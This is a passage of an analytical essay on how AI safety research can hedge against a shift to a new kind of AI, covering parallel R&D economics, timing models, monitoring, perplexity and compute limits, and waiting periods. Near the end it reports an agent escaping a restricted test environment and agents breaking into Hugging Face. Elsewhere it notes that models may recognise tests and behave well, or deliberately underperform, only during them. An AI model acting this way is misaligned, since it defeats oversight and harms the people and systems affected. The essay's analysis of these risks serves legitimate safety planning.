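Scherer objects that Nelson did not consider testing designs one after another. Building up to three in turn, and stopping at the first good one, costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is about $146 million, which is worse than building two, three or four at once. Scherer also simulated searches in which each trial had only a 1% chance of success. Two rounds of trials were substantially more profitable than one large round, but third and fourth rounds added little. If safety researchers have time for two rounds, this suggests trying a few cheap experiments on several alternatives before paying for a large experiment.

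*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects most clearly when planners want a large technical advance, don't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. The first two conditions describe AI safety well. The third holds for small experiments on known alternatives such as Mamba, but not for methods that haven't been thought of yet, since they can't be prototyped.

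A more serious difference is that the Air Force in Nelson's argument chooses which aircraft to finish, so it needs only one good design. Safety researchers have little say in what kind of AI developers build, and an excellent safety solution for transformers would help with their successor only to the extent that it transferred. Nelson's argument therefore applies better to rival safety techniques for one kind of AI than to rival kinds of AI.

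### A back-up that became the main plan

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how a hedge can work when the expected method fails. In 1942 its leaders had five ways of producing material for a bomb and could not tell which would be ready first. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that by dropping some of them "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". According to Scherer, the perceived order of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

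*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes what happened to the bomb designs. Most of the effort went into a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, also had a small group study implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. This plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so in a gun it would have gone off too early to explode properly. By July the leaders accepted that the plutonium gun would never work.

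Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, and it tested an implosion bomb a year later. The small group had not solved implosion, but it had produced important findings and a team that knew the subject. Oppenheimer also made sure the laboratory could return to the abandoned design. He stopped the associated plutonium purification in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month of progress.

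The leaders also added thermal diffusion, a weak way of enriching uranium that they had earlier rejected. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to supply slightly enriched material to the other plants. Lenfle argues that earlier theories treated the alternatives as fixed from the start, whereas these managers combined alternatives, added others and moved people between them. That supports keeping part of a safety budget uncommitted instead of assigning it all to today's candidate designs.

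But the project had almost unlimited money and leaders who could move a whole laboratory from one problem to another. The safety field is spread across companies, universities and charities, and nobody can order its researchers to change subjects. It might need a larger hedge than a single organisation, because it would be slower to move people after a surprise. The implosion group also knew exactly which material and weapon it was working on. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* warns that parallel development is not always appropriate and depends on five conditions that planners must meet together. It also advises planners to assess accurately how mature the key technologies are, which nobody can do for an unknown kind of AI.

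### When concentration pays

Using the square root means assuming that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the last. In new research programmes, returns often increase at first, because early work produces tools and trained people that make later work easier.

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, studied this problem for technologies such as energy sources. They divided production between two technologies whose costs follow Wright's law, so that making more of one makes it cheaper, with random shocks added. They then looked for the division that minimises

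expected total cost + *λ* × variance of total cost

where *λ* measures how much the planner dislikes risk. With *λ* at zero, the best plan puts everything into one technology, because splitting production slows the learning in both. With a high *λ*, it uses both. This differs from the standard theory of financial portfolios, in which buying more of a share does not improve it.

At moderate levels of risk aversion, two very different plans can be almost equally good. In one example, the best split was roughly 20 to 80, and which technology got the larger share depended on whether the learning exponent of one of them (*w* in the earlier formula for Wright's law) was above or below about 0.71. An estimate of 0.70, give or take 0.02, would not settle which to favour. In *Patterns of technological evolution*, Farmer (2009) showed that the investment a new energy technology would need to compete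 with coal is similarly sensitive to how fast its cost falls. The required investment was $30 billion if each doubling of production cut the cost by 25%, but $300 billion if it cut the cost by 15%.

If safety research has strong learning effects, a medium-sized hedge could be the worst choice. Two people without tools or other colleagues might achieve almost nothing on a new kind of system, while twenty might build a working research programme. The field might then do better to fund either a programme large enough for its researchers to learn quickly or only the preparation needed to start one later.

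Way and colleagues also found that the planning horizon matters. They compared a cheap, mature technology with a new one that cost twice as much but whose cost fell faster as more was made. Making any of the new one was worthwhile only if total future demand was at least about 20 times what its makers had already produced. With less demand, there would not be enough time to recover its early costs. A safety programme for a new method could likewise come too late to be useful if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

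Splitting effort between two technologies helps less when the same shock can hit both. For instance, two safety programmes that need readable activations would both fail on a system without them. A programme that relies on different assumptions is a better hedge, even if it looks weaker on its own.

Way and colleagues assume that the technologies are independent and interchangeable, and they note that their model needs them to be interchangeable. Their planner, like Nelson's Air Force, also chooses which technology to use, but safety researchers can't make that choice. The learning effects apply to safety research better than the planner's freedom to concentrate on whichever option improves fastest with experience.

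### When to start

Even a field that wants a hedge might do better to wait until it knows more about the next method. Researchers who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong problem or do something that others would have done anyway, perhaps more easily with later tools. Ord calls this nearsightedness in a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

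Other work is worth more when done early, such as finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction, learning lasting skills and attracting more people. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people later can't fully make up for lost years. When the kind of AI is unknown, Ord's argument supports training adaptable researchers over writing detailed plans.

But Ord wrote when he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. With less time left, there is less to gain from waiting. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's shared portfolio than for individual plans.

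Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to start early that Ord added to the 2014 essay as a postscript. If AI arrives soon, only the people working now can help, so each of them makes a larger difference. Cotton-Barratt compares the value of extra work on early and late AI with this formula:

(value for early AI) / (value for late AI) = (*p*<sub>early</sub>/*p*<sub>late</sub>) × (*n*<sub>early</sub>/*n*<sub>late</sub>) × (*r*<sub>late</sub>/*r*<sub>early</sub>)

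Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total useful work it will eventually receive. "Early" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "late" meant in the 50 years after that. Median estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI.

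A second version, which assumes that work done now attracts more work later, favours late AI by about 1.5 to 1. Switching from one person's estimates to another's could also reverse the result. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case was clearly negligible and that separate efforts for each might be better than one strategy for both. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents a later model and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

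When applied to methods instead of dates, the formula can favour either the present method or its successor. If language models become dangerous soon, they are the early case, and only today's researchers can help. Many more people could work on a successor that arrives in 2040, which is a reason to concentrate on the present method. But if the successor arrived as suddenly as Byrnes expects, it would receive very little work in total, so early preparation would be unusually valuable.

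Suppose *p* is 0.7, extra work on an unfamiliar successor is a tenth as relevant as extra work on the present method, and the present method will receive 50 times as much useful work in total as the successor. An extra unit of effort on the successor is then worth 0.43 × 0.1 × 50, or about twice as much as one on the present method. But if 10% of the work on the present method transfers to the successor, the successor receives at least a tenth as much useful work as the present method. The last factor then falls from 50 to at most 10, and the extra unit on the successor is worth less than half as much as one on the present method.

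## Practical hedges and their costs

A separate programme for an unknown successor is expensive, and its value falls quickly if present work transfers. Many hedges proposed or adopted by December 2026 are more modest. Some make present research easier to reuse, and others slow developers to give safety researchers time to respond.

### Making present research easier to reuse

A researcher with a new safety tool can test it on a second architecture before relying on it. Paulo and colleagues rebuilt transformer tools for Mamba, with fairly good results. Their models had just a few billion parameters, so the work needed modest computing power. But researchers still run such tests only occasionally. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, compared only transformers.

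The second model should lack whatever the tool relies on. Mamba is a good test for a tool that analyses attention, while a diffusion model is better for one that measures next-token predictions. The main objection is that all these models are neural networks trained on text, so success on all of them is only weak evidence that a tool would work on a brain-like system. The extra test also takes up researchers' time, and many of the tools don't yet work reliably on transformers.

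Behavioural tests need less adaptation because they use only inputs and outputs. METR and the UK AI Security Institute already run them on leading models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws that require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could learn about a new method before it produced any public score. That would help with the problem of secret research, but the evaluators might not be free to tell other safety researchers what they learned.

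The usual objection to behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects models to become more aware of both evaluation and training. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which itself depends on such tests.

Safety researchers could also keep staff, code and AI research agents ready to rerun important experiments on a new system within weeks. This is still mostly a proposal. The best precedent is the small implosion group at Los Alamos, which let the laboratory change course in two weeks. A team could rehearse by rerunning a fixed set of experiments on an unfamiliar open model and recording how long each took.

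A standby team needs access to the new system, which only the system's developer can give. The team also needs enough regular work to keep its skills and code up to date. Even then, it would need time to check what the results meant, and AI agents may not be able to shorten that time.

### Theory and the people who fund it

Theory that doesn't depend on a particular architecture could apply to designs nobody has thought of yet. Agent foundations is one example, and the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, is another. Its researchers want an AI to supply a mathematical proof that its proposed actions meet a safety requirement. A separate program would check the proof in the same way whether a transformer or some other system had produced it.

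The proof is only as reliable as its description of the world. Engineers can describe a power grid or a factory fairly precisely, but it is much harder to state mathematically what an assistant with internet access must never cause. Agent foundations has not been tested on the powerful systems it describes. There is therefore little evidence that either approach would protect people from a new kind of AI.

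Funders can hedge by spreading money across research agendas. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in early 2025 for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most concerned language models, but some covered more transparent architectures and the theory of why training favours some solutions over others. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for work ranging from complexity theory and economics to interpretability.

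These budgets don't show how much money would go to research that stays useful after a change of method. A programme can cover many subjects that all depend on language models, and funders can only choose among the applications they receive. Spreading money also achieves less if research has increasing returns. Divided equally, $40 million would give each of the 21 areas about $1.9 million, which might support a small team for a year or two but not a large research programme. ARIA avoids this problem by giving a larger budget to one approach, but it may have chosen the wrong one.

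### Undertakings to keep reasoning readable

Developers could promise to keep their models' reasoning readable, or to avoid designs that are harder to oversee. Korbak and colleagues asked them to consider this when choosing an architecture. Pachocki proposes a firmer rule: developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as one milestone. The present monitors could therefore stop working under this rule, as long as something replaced them before developers went further.

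OpenAI already uses an extra 20% of computation for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If a company had that overhead on all its computing, and its computing grew fourfold a year, it would be about seven weeks behind a rival that did no monitoring. Giving up a more capable architecture could set the company back much further.

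The main objection to voluntary promises is that a company that keeps one may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Reports that OpenAI's Astra would reason partly in internal numbers show that the temptation to give up readable reasoning may be strong. A company can also keep a promise about readability without achieving the promise's purpose, since readable text may leave out the reasoning that matters.

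### A safeguard tied to a method: limits on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before, as a shared measure. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

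The logarithm of a model's perplexity is its loss on unseen text, so lower is better. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually comes *i*-th in a text of *n* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

At a log-perplexity of 0.70, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 50% on average (the geometric mean).

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that other techniques mostly use what pre-training has produced. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. It found that transformers with the same loss did equally well on various tests, even if they differed in size and amount of training data, but it predates reasoning models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at log-perplexities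 of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's range would take about eleven months at the old pace but about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on safeguards for models in that range.

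Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman's proposal four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures, which use an internal Anthropic index with scores close to Epoch's ECI. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

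Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress over that time came from post-training and reasoning, a change of method that made the capability trend steeper. An agreement among companies in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted most of that progress.

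Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At the same perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result applies to other companies' models, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would move researchers and computers to the kinds of training it didn't restrict.

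Kaplan also objects that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A limit on one training method could therefore speed up the move to another.

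Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

Even honest measurements are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. Companies would also need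 a shared test text, since outsiders cannot easily check a measurement made on OpenAI's private code.

Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan is arguing for the other measurements more than rejecting the idea. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers that speedup, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. These measures would still make sense if the next system didn't predict text.

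### Limits on training computation

Many existing and proposed rules use training computation instead. Regulators can apply such a rule to any architecture, and they can estimate computation from the chips a company uses. These rules become less effective as methods improve, because better methods need less computation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, he warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>.

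Lowering the threshold helps only if the next method still needs large training runs. Byrnes's guess for a brain-like system comes to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, 1/500 of the lower threshold. Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability with little computation, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

The figures also matter for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres. backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) worries that unmonitored centres may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, since McCandlish said only "most", and that whether unmonitored centres can train dangerous models depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need.

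The table compares these limits with a limit based on tests of the finished model.

| Change in AI development | Limit on training computation | Limit on perplexity | Limit on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient pre-training | Allows better models below the limit | Applies | Applies |
| More reinforcement learning | Applies only if total computation is large | Does not measure the gain | Applies |
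| A new network that predicts text | Applies only to large runs | Applies | Applies |
| A system that does not predict text | Applies only to large runs | Has nothing to measure | Applies if the tests cover its abilities |

Test results cover the most cases, but they are available only after some training, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Combining limits is safer than choosing one, because a new method would have to avoid all of them. However, some harmless models would also exceed a limit.

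### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal for slowing down AI research doesn't depend on how a model works. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human understanding.

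Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and considers 14 days hopelessly short. The commitment applies only to research on improving capabilities, so Anthropic could still study the new model's safety or use it for safety research during that time.

Waiting periods and standby teams would work well together. If a team needed three weeks to rerun its experiments on a new kind of system, a 60-day wait would leave more than a month to interpret the results and respond, while a 14-day wait would end before the experiments were finished.

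Two estimates suggest that the delays would be modest. They appear in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't independently confirm each other.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
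|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | — | — | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | — |

Each new model brings another wait, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But it is shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months per model if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. The 14-day and 60-day results suggest that it grows more slowly, which would make the required wait longer.

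These forecasts assume that AI improves through a series of models, each helping to build the next. A sudden change of method would fit that pattern badly. If one training run produced a superintelligent system, as Byrnes thinks possible, the danger would begin before the waiting period. The rule also restricts only the use of a finished model, so during the wait a company could train a larger system by the same new method, using its older models as assistants.

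Lifland favours longer waiting periods and limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such limits would slow both the search for new methods and the improvement of old ones, but they would have less effect on methods that researchers could find through small experiments. Anthropic is delaying a pre-training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

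### Helping the next method along

Safety research on a new design could help developers build it. Preference learning began as safety work and later helped make chatbots successful products. A researcher who learned why a brain-like system was unstable, or how to direct it, might remove the obstacle that kept it from being useful. Partly for this reason, Byrnes wants researchers to keep their most important ideas secret.

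The risk differs greatly between hedges. Running behavioural tests reveals little about how to build a system, and testing a tool on Mamba uses a design that is already public. Designing a new architecture that people can monitor is much riskier, because its inventors must make it perform well before any company will adopt it. They could share their results with evaluators and a few developers first, but then other safety researchers would have less time to prepare.

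Sharing measurements can also help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity figures gave rivals a clearer picture of its position, and McCandlish accepted a similar disadvantage when he disclosed Anthropic's use of computation. Both thought the information important enough to publish anyway. A company that discovered a much better method would have a stronger reason to keep quiet, so these disclosures are weak evidence that it would warn anyone.

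### Taking people away from present dangers

Present systems already cause serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The Next Web describes a separate case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents refused to manipulate people but broke other rules they were supposed to follow. Anyone who moves from such problems to those of a hypothetical successor leaves a real gap in the work on present systems.

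This objection is strongest against teams that specialise in one possible successor, because their work may never be needed. Theory also takes researchers away from present systems, although many theorists might not be good at testing chatbots or interested in doing so. Behavioural tests, embedded evaluators and waiting periods are easier to justify because they help with language models too. A standby team can investigate incidents in current systems between rehearsals, which would keep it in practice and give it results to compare with those from a new system.
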